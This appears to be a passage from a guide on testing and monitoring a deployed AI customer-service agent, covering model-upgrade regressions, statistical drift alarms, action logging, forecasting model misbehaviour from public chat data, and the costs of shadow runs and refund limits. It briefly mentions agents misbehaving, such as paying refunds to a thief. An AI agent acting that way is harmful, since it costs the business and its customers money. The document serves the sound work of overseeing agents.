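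Nubank reruns its full set of offline tests before it changes models. When it moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the newer model stopped looking up customer data before answering, because the instructions had never explicitly required it. Adding one instruction solved the problem. So a better model can break an agent that had passed its test. Suppliers may also update a model unasked, so the shop should lock the exact version in its settings if the supplier allows it.

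An alarm for a falling success rate has to allow for chance. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends comparing each release with the one before and separating real declines from normal variation between runs. If the shop grades 200 requests a week and the true success rate is 84%, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of eight weeks will fall below 78%. A two-week average will almost never fall that low. If the true rate drops to 74%, the two-week average will fall below 78% about 96% of the time.

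Waiting for disputes would delay this alarm by five weeks, so employees should grade a sample within days. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises keeping records of the agent's actions for at least the whole rollout, indexed by task, date and outcome. Those records also provide the next temporal holdout.

### Waiting for fresh data

Old data can make forecasts less accurate, and the size of the error depends on the behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) forecasts the misbehaviour of recent OpenAI models from WildChat, a public set of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, however, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about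 37 times as large as for the rest. Age is only part of the reason, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little tool use.

Waiting for fresh data costs money too. A two-week shadow run takes seven weeks if the shop waits for every dispute, and about 6,700 requests arrive in that time. At the costs used for the pass mark, an agent with a success rate of 84% saves $1.20 per request, so waiting forgoes about $8,100. An agent that succeeds only 74% of the time loses $0.80 per request, or about $5,400 if the shop launches it at once and notices after seven weeks. On these figures, waiting pays only if the chance that the agent is the bad one exceeds

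1.20 / (1.20 + 0.80) = 60%.

Severe failures lower the threshold. If the bad agent also pays $5,000 to a thief once in every 1,000 requests, it loses another $5 per request, and the threshold falls to about 17%. The shop can avoid much of both costs by letting the agent decide small refunds immediately, with a firm limit in the payment system, and keeping large refunds in a shadow run.
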